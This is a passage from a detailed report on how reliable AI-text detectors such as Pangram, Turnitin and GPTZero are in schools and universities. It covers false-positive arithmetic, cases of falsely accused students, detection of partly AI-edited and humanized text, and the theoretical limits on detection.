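odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / FPR)

Here recall divided by the false positive rate is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. If a teacher thinks there is a 2% chance that a student used AI, the odds are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 90, making them 90 to 49, a probability of about 65%. That is a good reason to ask questions but a poor basis for punishment. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, a flag would multiply the odds by 9,000 and raise the probability to over 99%.

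Using a detector can also change the base rate. Reagle, who teaches a university communication course, had Pangram check samples of his students' reading responses. It flagged 42% of the fall 2025 sample. The following semester, he told students that he was running Pangram on everything, gave zeros for AI-written responses and required version histories. The share flagged fell to 6%. Reagle doesn't know whether his students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. If they stopped, a larger share of the remaining flags would be wrong, even with the same detector.

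### One error in 10,000, over a whole degree

Even a very low error rate can affect many students if a university checks everything they write. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimated that a student writes 500 to 1,000 pieces during a four-year degree, counting each answer within an assignment separately. He concluded that 5% to 10% of students would be falsely accused at some point if Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is accurate.

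If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* pieces of work is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which gives 4.9% for 500 pieces and 9.5% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, so the result depends on the assumptions behind it.

The error rate now has some independent support. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or about 1 in 10,000. With only two errors, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 3,000. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages. These results are for web pages, though, and Pangram's error rate may be higher on the short coursework answers that make up much of Narayanan's total.

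The number of checks is easier to dispute. If a university scanned only full assignments, say five in each of 30 courses, a student's chance of a false flag over a degree would fall to 1.5%. Penn (2026), in *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations*, assumes 60 assignments a year and an error rate of 0.02%, which gives each student a 1.2% chance every year. From this he calculates that there would be 200,000 expulsions a year if every university adopted Pangram and severely punished every student it flagged. That figure is a worst case, because Pangram advises against acting on a flag alone.

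Penn also notes that errors aren't independent, because some writers and assignments are more likely to trigger them. Liam Dugan, who led the RAID benchmark, told Requarth that most people might never get a false positive, while others get more than their share because they "just happen to write like AI".

If errors cluster on the same students, fewer students are falsely flagged, but the total number of false flags stays the same. Imagine 10,000 students who each hand in 1,000 pieces of their own writing. At 1 error in 10,000, a detector makes about 1,000 false flags. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 950 students. If they all fall on the same 100 students, the other 99% are never flagged, but each of the 100 is flagged about ten times. Clustering would therefore make Narayanan's percentage too high, but the few students affected would be much worse off.

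The admissions data allow a rough check of whether errors cluster on the same applicants. With "Mixed" and low-confidence labels included, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020. Each applicant submitted five essays, so if errors were independent, about 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. If errors had always affected all five of an applicant's essays, only 1.4% of applicants would have had a flag. The actual figure was 6.4%. Pangram's figure for the same year was similar, at 6.3%.

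Errors in this data were therefore only slightly clustered, and Narayanan's assumption holds up fairly well. But the check covers only five essays per person, and it relies on the looser labels because the strict "AI" labels produced too few errors for the same calculation. A small group of writers with a very high error rate could also go unnoticed in the totals.

Different detectors often misjudge the same essays. If the seven detectors in the 2023 experiment had made independent errors at an average rate of 61%, they would have unanimously flagged at most about three of the TOEFL essays, but they unanimously flagged 18. When a teacher checks a suspicious essay with a second detector, agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, especially if both products work in similar ways.

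### Turnitin's 1% and Vanderbilt's decision

Turnitin's best-known claim is that its false positive rate is below 1%. *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers*, a 2023 newspaper column, reported that the company said this applied only to documents in which the software found more than 20% AI writing. Turnitin gave no rate for documents with lower scores. It now hides those scores, which include many of the doubtful cases.

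Turnitin also acknowledged a false positive rate of 4% for individual sentences. At that rate, a 50-sentence essay written entirely by a student would have two sentences highlighted as AI on average, so a teacher who treats highlights as evidence could suspect almost any student.

Before Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, it estimated how many papers the detector would wrongly flag. According to GradPilot's *AI Detector False Positives Are Mathematically Unavoidable*, the university had processed about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. GradPilot, which sells services to applicants, describes this as 750 students, but one student can have several papers. The estimate is still reasonable because people had written nearly all the papers, as ChatGPT came out only at the end of November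 that year.

There is still little independent evidence on Turnitin's real false-positive rate. Turnitin declined to make its service available when Bloomberg tested detectors for *Do AI Detectors Work?*. In a study that Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the wholly human ones. Fewer than 81 of the essays were wholly human, so a detector with a true rate of 1% or even 3% would often flag none of them.

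### Where universities stand in 2026

Universities have reached opposite conclusions about AI detectors, partly because some rely on older evidence. *The Case Against AI Detectors*, from Bowdoin's Hastings Initiative, rejects the tools and cites the 2023 TOEFL experiment as its evidence of bias. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a teaching guide from Idaho, names Turnitin, Pangram and GPTZero as the most valid detectors but warns that a score doesn't prove AI use. Bowdoin's claim about bias needs newer evidence because it depends on the error rate, unlike its other reasons, such as distrust in the classroom.

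Langford, writing on an academic jobs site, reports that Curtin University in Australia and the University of Waterloo in Canada planned to phase out AI detection by 2026. Many schools are still buying detectors. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports that districts from Utah to Alabama were spending thousands of dollars on them, and that Broward County in Florida was paying more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin. Mike Perkins, who researches academic integrity at British University Vietnam, told NPR that such tools are "not fit for purpose".

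Even teachers who trust a detector may not want to keep using it. Reagle was satisfied with Pangram's accuracy, but more students than ever dropped his courses in the first week, and he received his worst teaching evaluations since 2019. He now plans to replace graded reading responses with in-class quizzes.

### Accused students

Adelphi University in New York accused a student, Orion Newby, of cheating after Turnitin scored one of his essays as 100% AI. The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit* reports his family's account that he worked from handwritten notes and spent hours with tutors refining the essay sentence by sentence. He argued in his lawsuit that this tutoring, meant to help with his disabilities, had produced the polished style that Turnitin flagged.

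Other detectors scored the essay 0%, according to the Dutch-language article *AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector*. The court found for Newby on grounds concerning the university's disciplinary procedure. The ruling is a warning to universities about how they handle a flag, but it doesn't show how often Turnitin is wrong.

ABA Journal reports that a senior at the University at Buffalo was accused of cheating on three assignments because Turnitin flagged them. She convinced the university that she hadn't cheated, then started a petition against the software that drew more than 1,000 signatures. The university said its instructors must have evidence beyond the detector's result. If each assignment had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of all three being flagged would be one in a million. Turnitin scans so many students' work that rare events will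 happen to someone, but the case also fits Dugan's view that some people's writing is repeatedly misclassified.

In England and Wales, students can appeal to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. It published summaries of four AI cases in July 2025 and upheld or partly upheld three of the complaints, according to *Catching the wrong students* (2026) by HEPI, a higher education think tank. HEPI also describes a case in which the ombudsman faulted a university for never considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

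That criticism of the university is fair, because a panel should ask how well a tool works for the student in front of it. HEPI also says that a substantial body of research shows Turnitin to be less reliable for these students. But the 2023 experiment didn't include Turnitin, and the company's own figures show almost no gap on longer texts. A panel looking into this in 2026 would find better reasons to worry about short submissions, loose labels and the 1% error rate that applies to everyone.

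Students have usually cleared themselves with records of how they wrote. ABA Journal describes a law student whose school accused her of using AI on an appellate brief. She had spent eight weeks on the brief and kept extensive documentation, including her instructor's feedback, and the school dismissed the case. A student who writes an essay in one sitting and saves only the final file has much less evidence of having written it.

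## What happens when a text is partly AI-written or disguised?

An OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied, such as edits, critiques or translations. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Pangram employees, cites this figure as a reason to build detectors that can give answers other than "human" or "AI". Pangram now sells such a detector.

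A detector can look for the boundary between a paragraph written by a person and one written by a chatbot. If the chatbot instead paraphrases the person's paragraph, every sentence combines human ideas with AI wording, so there is no boundary to find. *Unibuc* (2026) describes a research competition to sort texts into six categories: human-written, started by a person and continued by AI, polished by AI, AI-written and then disguised, AI-written and then edited by a person, and deeply mixed.

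These categories still give little information about who had the ideas, which Desai and colleagues considered separately. When people had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human in 96% of the texts. A teacher can't tell from that label whether the thinking was original.

### One flag under two rules

For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026, Jonathan Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame had a language model rewrite the abstracts of published papers. Pangram flagged 197 of the 306 older abstracts after a rewrite that used only the abstract itself. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the rules allow:

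| Pangram's result | If the rules ban all AI | If the rules allow AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| 197 flagged | Correct detections | False accusations |
| 109 not flagged | Misses | Correctly cleared |

The same 64% is therefore a detection rate at one university and a false accusation rate at another. Karr and colleagues avoid calling it a false positive rate, because that term normally refers to text written without AI.

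### The Notre Dame study

Karr and colleagues used 642 English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one from the abstract alone, one from the abstract and the article, and one from the article alone. The researchers ran everything through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They then put the texts through the humanizer Undetectable AI and tested them again.

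| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article as context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

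The clean result on the older originals is good news for both detectors, though with 306 texts the true error rate could still be about 1%. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which scientists used AI. They also varied greatly by field:

| Field, 2023–25 | Originals flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Light rewrites flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% |
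| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% |

Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and warn universities to expect more flags outside the sciences. But their vocabulary analysis pools human originals with AI rewrites, so we can't tell from it whether such words get human writing flagged. The older abstracts are better evidence of whether style causes flags. Neither detector flagged any of the 152 abstracts in political science and theology from 2013 to 2015, while Pangram flagged 25% of the recent ones. If the normal style of these fields were the cause, some of the older abstracts should have been flagged too. It's more likely that many recent authors used AI, although academic style may also have changed since 2015.

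Detectors flagged "light" rewrites at high rates, but they might flag a student who only fixes typos with AI much less often. Karr and colleagues present these rewrites as a stand-in for editing that university guidelines allow, but they prompted Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and required at least some changes. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond correcting grammar.

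On the older abstracts, Pangram distinguished light rewrites from the human-written originals with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for GPTZero. It was detecting that a model had reworded the text, which some universities allow. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this problem. On the recent abstracts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of light rewrites that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

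Karr and colleagues conclude that someone who honestly uses AI for editing is more likely to be punished than someone who cheats with a humanizer. The numbers support this for the humanizer they tested, but an undisguised, wholly AI-written abstract would still be flagged more often than an AI-edited one.

The study covers short published abstracts, not student essays, and uses one rewriting model and one humanizer. Pangram gave the researchers access to its API.

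### Slight polishing in Arabic

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, the study mentioned earlier for ZeroGPT's false flags, also tested AI-polished writing. It started with 400 human-written articles from 2020 or earlier. Ten language models polished each article at four levels, from 10% to 75%, producing 16,000 edited versions.

Originality.ai correctly identified 92% of the untouched articles as human. After Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them at the 10% level, it identified only 12% as human. Claude Sonnet 4, also tested as a detector, dropped from 83.5% to 57.6% when Llama 3 had slightly polished the articles.

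A result this extreme should worry anyone who uses a two-way detector where light editing is allowed. However, 10% was the amount of editing the researchers requested, and the models may have changed more. The researchers discarded a polished article only if its similarity to the original was below 5%, while an earlier English study had required at least 85%. Originality.ai has also since replaced its detector.

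### How EditLens estimates the amount of editing

EditLens tries to estimate how much AI changed a text without seeing the original. To train it, Thai and colleagues collected human texts from before ChatGPT and had language models edit them. Their 303 editing instructions ranged from fixing mistakes to adding description. Because they had both versions of each text, they could measure the change:

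Δ(*x*, *y*) = 1 − sim(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the original, *y* is the edited version, and sim is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.95 gives a Δ of 0.05. Thai and colleagues tried two measures of similarity, one based on the meaning of the whole text and the other on how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original. The network takes only *y* as input and learns to predict Δ. With the meaning-based measure, a Δ below 0.03 counts as no AI editing, so an added comma doesn't make a human text count as mixed.

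To check these measures, three people who read a lot of AI writing compared 100 pairs of edited texts and chose the one in each pair that they thought AI had changed more. Their agreement with the measures was about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent, but readers could still easily disagree with the measures about a particular text.

Thai and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is best.

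| Detector | Three-way accuracy | F1 on AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.2% | 0.87 |
| GPTZero | 74.7% | 0.51 |
| Pangram (older version) | 73.0% | 0.43 |
| Binoculars | 48.5% | 0.37 |

The older Pangram did badly on edited text because it gave nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1. EditLens had an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of text as the test. Its average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails and 0.85 on text from a Llama model, neither of which it had trained on. Both scores are still well above GPTZero's 0.73 on the main test.

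A good editing score should also respond to AI wording and ignore other changes. The score rose by an average of 0.38 when AI edited human texts, but barely changed when AI edited AI-written texts. In one collection of AI drafts revised by human experts, the score fell in 89% of cases. Thai and colleagues also applied nine of Grammarly's standard editing commands to human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while requests for a summary or more detail produced the highest.

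### Four labels in Pangram 3

Pangram built EditLens into version 3.0 of its commercial detector, released in December 2025. This version labels text as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. According to The Decoder, light assistance covers spelling, grammar and translation, while moderate assistance means that AI probably rewrote larger sections or added material. Counting translation as light assistance is debatable, since the AI supplies every word of the final text.

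Pangram reports how often human-written essays get each label:

| Label | Share of human essays |
|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 99.84% |
| Lightly AI-assisted | 0.14% (1 in 700) |
| Moderately AI-assisted | 0.013% (1 in 7,500) |
| Fully AI-generated | 0.0064% (1 in 15,000) |

By Pangram's own count, a human-written essay is about 20 times as likely to be labeled "lightly assisted" as "AI-generated". The independent figures are worse, with Pangram 3.1 labeling 1.4% to 2.8% of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT "AI" or "Mixed". The additional labels make it easier to apply a rule that allows light AI editing, but a school that punishes light AI editing would be relying on Pangram's least reliable label.

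Someone still has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written or AI-edited. Pew Research Center ran an open version of EditLens on web pages in 2026 and counted scores of 0.2 or higher as "meaningful" signs of AI writing or editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) put the boundary between human and edited text at 0.16. A page scoring 0.18 would count as edited under the paper's cutoff but fall below Pew's.

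### Blended texts that come back all human or all AI

For *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017. AI had written 23% of the result, but Pangram classified it as 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer says that in dozens of trials with blended texts he never got a mixed result.

DeBoer began testing after a reader accused him of using AI in an older essay. Pangram labeled a passage of about 300 words 100% AI, but labeled the whole 5,000-word essay 100% human. It also labeled smaller pieces of the disputed passage 100% human. DeBoer says he never uses AI for his writing. Even if he had, the verdicts on the passage and the whole essay would contradict each other.

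The way Pangram divides a document may be part of the explanation. According to Pangram (2026), version 3.1 splits a text into windows and labels each one. When Pangram changed how version 3.3 divides long documents, it said only those over 450 words would be affected, which suggests that shorter texts may form a single segment. A 310-word blend would then get one label for the whole text. However, DeBoer doesn't say which version he used, and this wouldn't explain why a suspicious passage went unflagged in a 5,000-word essay.

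Pangram sometimes gives mixed results, such as the 44% AI score for one of the newspaper op-eds. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports another from that November, when Pangram 4.1 rated a 2024 journal article 93% human. The segments it labeled human with high confidence included some passages that the article credited to ChatGPT. In a separate trial, sentences changed category when only the text around them had changed.

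These few hand-picked texts can't give an error rate, but they are a good reason to treat a percentage or a highlighted passage as weaker evidence than a verdict on a wholly human or wholly AI document, where Pangram's record is much better.

### Detection when the rules depend on the request

Most tests of mixed text use documents that researchers assembled automatically. For a more realistic test, *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change and every request to an AI assistant. The researchers kept 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI. On average, AI had supplied about half the words, and authorship switched between human and AI 23 times per text.

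Dycke and colleagues identified seven definitions of AI-generated text and tested detectors on six of them. Four of the results for GPTZero and Pangram show how much the definition matters:

| What counts as AI | F1 (GPTZero / Pangram) | Permitted text flagged (GPTZero / Pangram) |
|---|---|---|
| A document at least half AI-written | 0.91 / 0.93 | 12% / 16% |
| A sentence at least half AI-written | 0.87 / 0.85 | 18% / 34% |
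| An AI sentence that supplies a key idea or answers the task | 0.45 / 0.44 | 50% / 56% |
| An AI sentence from any request beyond polishing | 0.26 / 0.25 | 54% / 60% |

The last three rows cover the same sentences and differ only in which ones count as AI-written. A university that allows AI polishing but bans AI drafting applies something like the rule in the last row, and both products flagged more than half of the sentences that rule permits. This isn't surprising, because a detector analyzes only the final sentence, not the user's request to the AI.

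The F1 scores make the products look worse against their competitors than they are. An open detector called ADAL scored 0.57 under the last rule by flagging nearly everything, which would make it useless to a university. The 12% and 16% in the first row should also be read with care, because they include texts that were up to half AI-written and because Dycke and colleagues counted "Mixed" verdicts as AI.

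*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) turns human documents into AI text step by step and labels a document as AI once it contains any AI-edited content. An essay with one AI-edited sentence would count as AI under this rule but as human under the half-the-document rule.

Some researchers are trying to replace the single verdict. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the editing of each word and summarizes the text as

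*S* = *Q* × *M*

where *Q* is the share of the text that AI edited and *M* is how heavily it edited that share. If AI rewrote a fifth of an essay completely, *S* is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If it lightly touched every sentence, *S* might be 1 × 0.2, which is also 0.2. A teacher would probably treat these essays differently, but a single editing score can't separate them. The overall scores agree closely with those of EditLens, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

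*Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also works word by word. A single word's score is very noisy, so the method averages it with the scores of neighboring words. Averaging over more words reduces the noise but blurs the boundary between authors, so the method widens the window only while the wider average remains consistent with the narrower ones. In a demonstration on just one abstract, written jointly by a person and an AI, it assigned 94% of the words to the right author. The method still assumes that each word has a single author, which doesn't hold for paraphrased text.

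### Why humanizer results conflict

Tests of text that a humanizer has rewritten give wildly different answers, even for the same detector:

| Test | Humanizers | Humanized AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues, 2025 | Several fluent tools | GPTZero 65%, Pangram's research model 3% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | StealthGPT | GPTZero 26% to 77%, Pangram at most 5% |
| Adam and Cui, 2026 | More than 12 tools | GPTZero 8%, Pangram 3.2 32% |
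| Karr and colleagues, 2026 | Undetectable AI | GPTZero 96%, Pangram 3.2 97% to 99% |
| Pangram's own figures, 2026 | 13 tools | Pangram 4 1% |

The Decoder reported the last result, which comes from the company's benchmarks. In both vendor tests that compared rival products, the vendor's own detector did best, perhaps because it had been trained on output from the same humanizers.

Updates to the detector explain only some of the differences between test results. Pangram (2026) lists better detection of humanized text among the improvements in version 3.3, so Karr and colleagues' result may already be out of date. But the same version, Pangram 3.2, missed 32% of humanized texts in one test and at least 97% in another.

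How often a detector catches humanized text depends heavily on which humanizer was used. Masrour and colleagues sorted 19 tools by the quality of their writing and ran their main tests on the most fluent group. That group excluded Undetectable AI, whose output they described as poorly written and full of typos. Pangram later said that it detects fluent humanized text more often than clumsy text, so its good results on fluent tools don't rule out a terrible result on Undetectable AI.

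Even for the same humanizer, results can differ greatly between tests. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyzed an October 2026 leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The humanizers' average "human" scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, and Undetectable AI, which had defeated both detectors at Notre Dame, scored lowest. The detectors, settings and dates may have differed between the two tests, and the texts did differ. The leaderboard used 33 essays, blog posts, emails and other pieces, while the Notre Dame abstracts averaged about 180 words before humanizing. Short scientific prose may be harder to judge, and most of the style imitations that detectors missed in Epoch AI's test were also scientific.

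Humanizers can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether their humanized abstracts kept their original meaning, so some of those that passed as human may have been useless as abstracts.

These results also depend on the detector's threshold. At its default setting, GPTZero caught 35% of Masrour and colleagues' humanized texts and flagged 1.5% of human ones. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, it caught 60%. Changing the training data of Pangram's research model produced a similar trade-off between detection and false positives. Without humanized training data, the model caught 73% of the disguised texts and flagged 0.27% of human writing. Adding output from the fluent humanizers raised the detection rate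 to 97%, but false positives rose to 3.4%. When Masrour and colleagues trained it on output from all the humanizers, including the clumsy ones, the false positive rate reached 6%.

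## Is there a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do?

If a person and a language model were equally likely to produce a passage, no analysis of the words could show which of them did. In 2023, Sadasivan et al. expressed this limit as a formula in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* and concluded that once language models are good enough, even the best possible detector will do only slightly better than guessing. The later journal version describes the formula more modestly, as offering "insights into the fundamental challenges of reliable detection".

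The formula is correct, but it depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, which nobody can measure directly.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different two sources of text are. Schnell pictures the sources as two lotteries, one human and one AI, in which every possible text has some chance of being drawn. TV is 0 if every text has the same chance in both lotteries, and 1 if no text could come from both:

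TV = ½ · Σ |*P*_A(*x*) − *P*_H(*x*)| = 1 − Σ min{*P*_A(*x*), *P*_H(*x*)}

Here *P*_A(*x*) and *P*_H(*x*) are the chances that the AI and the human source produce text *x*, and the sums run over all possible texts. The last sum is the overlap. Take an invented question with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Chance from a human | Chance from AI | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
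| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The overlap is 0.6, so the total variation distance is 0.4. A detector that flags only the third answer catches 60% of AI answers and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. The difference is 40 percentage points, which equals the total variation distance, and no other rule can make it larger.

This holds in general, because a detector's flags pick out a set of texts, and TV is the largest possible difference between the chances that the two sources give to any set. Therefore

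recall ≤ FPR + TV

### From recall to AUROC

AUROC equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A perfect detector has an area of 1. The inequality keeps the curve on or below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises steadily until recall reaches 1, at a false positive rate of 1 − TV. This cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the square. Two of its sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and

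AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at an FPR of 1% | Lowest possible error with equal numbers of human and AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |

At a TV of 0.9, the formula allows an AUROC of up to 0.995, but a school that tolerates a 1% false positive rate must still miss at least 9% of AI texts. Even the best possible detector may fall short of the AUROC limit. In the three-answer example, it reaches 0.76, while the formula allows 0.82.

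Schnell points out that perfect detection requires a TV of exactly 1, which means that no text could come from both sources. That is implausible for ordinary prose, since a person could type any sentence a model can. But unavoidable errors can still be very rare, since the lowest possible error rate at a TV of 0.9999 is 0.005%.

### Longer texts and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample from the same source. Small differences between human and AI sentences can add up over many sentences.

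Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.1. The best rule is to call a text AI if more than half its sentences show the habit. If the sentences are independent, this rule is right 55% of the time with one sentence, about 69% with 25, 84% with 101 and 98% with 401.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

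(1/*δ*²) · ln(1/(1 − *ε*))

where *δ* is the TV for one sample and *ε* is the AUROC one wants to reach. Halving the distance between human and AI writing therefore quadruples the number of samples, while raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it.

This doesn't contradict Sadasivan et al. Soheil Feizi, one of their team, said in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* that reliable detection is theoretically impossible, but he was talking about a single random sentence. Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a social media account with many posts. A teacher usually has one essay of perhaps 25 sentences, a length that gives the right answer only 69% of the time in the invented example. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) compares this "one-shot" problem to verifying authorship without any known sample of the person's writing.

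Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 when a detector compares single words to 0.97 when it compares six-word sequences. This is weak evidence because they used only 500 human and 500 AI passages from each collection. Most six-word sequences occur just once in a sample that small, so even two sets of human passages would seem to have little in common.

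Their tests of real detectors are more convincing. As passages got longer, the AUROC of OpenAI's old detectors and ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of one of OpenAI's detectors by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts.

### When sentences are not independent

The simplest version of the argument assumes that the samples are independent. But sentences in an essay share a subject, a writer and often a prompt, so the second sentence provides some of the same evidence as the first. In the extreme case, where the habit appears in either every sentence of an essay or none, 25 sentences are no more informative than one.

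Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to text divided into topics, where the sentences within each topic depend on one another with strength *ρ*. The number of sentences needed for detection grows with *ρ* and with the number of sentences per topic. Detection remains possible with enough text, but an essay has a fixed length and may be too short.

A harder problem is that people write differently from one another. Suppose two people in every 100 naturally write exactly as a language model does. TV then can't exceed 0.98, however long the texts are, because those two people's writing always overlaps with the model's. A detector that caught all AI text would also flag everything those two people wrote, and longer texts would only raise its confidence score for the wrong answer.

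Schnell therefore rejects the idea of a single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft are different sources, and so are different models and prompts. A general detector has to work for every plausible pair of human and AI sources, and a large total variation distance for one pair doesn't guarantee a large one for the next. Chakraborty and colleagues think human diversity helps detection because it makes it hard for a model to match human writing exactly. But a model that writes like only some people can still cause those people to be falsely accused.

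### Does the limit explain the errors in tests?

Since recall can't exceed FPR + TV, TV must be at least as large as any detector's recall minus its FPR. A good test result therefore shows that the human and AI texts in that test were far apart, while a bad result could mean either that they were close or that the detector missed the difference.

By this measure, the limit doesn't explain most of the failures of 2023. Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts with almost no false positives, so the TV for those texts was at least about 0.9. Other detectors did badly on similar text because their methods were poor. The leading detectors' nearly perfect results on text from plain prompts imply an even higher TV for the kinds of writing tested.

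On Nakajima and Mizuno's scientific abstracts, Pangram missed 79.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. A much smaller detector, built on a 125-million-parameter model and trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, caught 97.4% of them while flagging 1% of human abstracts. The total variation distance (TV) between the human abstracts and the rewrites must therefore have been about 0.96 or more. Pangram flagged far fewer human abstracts, which may account for some of its misses, but the text contained most of the information needed to detect the rewrites.

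The small detector had an easier task, since it only had to recognize one model's rewrites of abstracts from one journal. Detectors like it often failed on other models' rewrites. One trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, and those trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. GPT-4's rewrites and the newer models' rewrites were both easy to tell from human writing, but by different features.

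Combining the detectors solved much of this problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 together and set the threshold for the whole group, false positives stayed near 1% and the median detection rate was 99.3%. The group still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The limit probably matters more for very short or lightly edited texts. If a model corrects one comma in a student's essay, the result is almost exactly what the student could have written alone, and no future detector will reliably find the edit. For texts that fall between that case and an essay generated from a plain prompt, including texts reworked by humanizers, nobody knows how many of the detectors' errors are avoidable.

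### Why models don't simply write like people

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection will work only for a time, because language models are meant to match human writing and keep getting closer to it. Matching human writing is the goal of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of text written mostly by people. Companies then train this "base model" further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This second stage, called post-training, rewards polished and helpful text, which can differ from what people normally write.

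*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, which also ranked seven detectors, measured the effect of post-training by giving base models and their post-trained versions the same openings of human texts to continue. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation and filtered out garbled base-model output.

| Detector | Base-model text flagged | Post-trained text flagged |
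|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

The researchers also searched a large collection of text from before 2023 for word sequences that matched the continuations. Human continuations had the longest matches, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models. The search didn't use a detector, so it independently supports the detectors' results.

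In another experiment, the researchers found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished its post-trained version from its base version, and suppressed that pattern while the model wrote. The share of text that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of the 11 models, and by less than six points for two others. They had used Pangram to choose which pattern to suppress, but most other detectors also flagged less of the text.

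Much of what commercial detectors recognize is therefore a style that post-training adds, which a company could reduce. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) likewise found that further training on base-style text made models look human to detectors again, even though the training wasn't designed to fool detectors.

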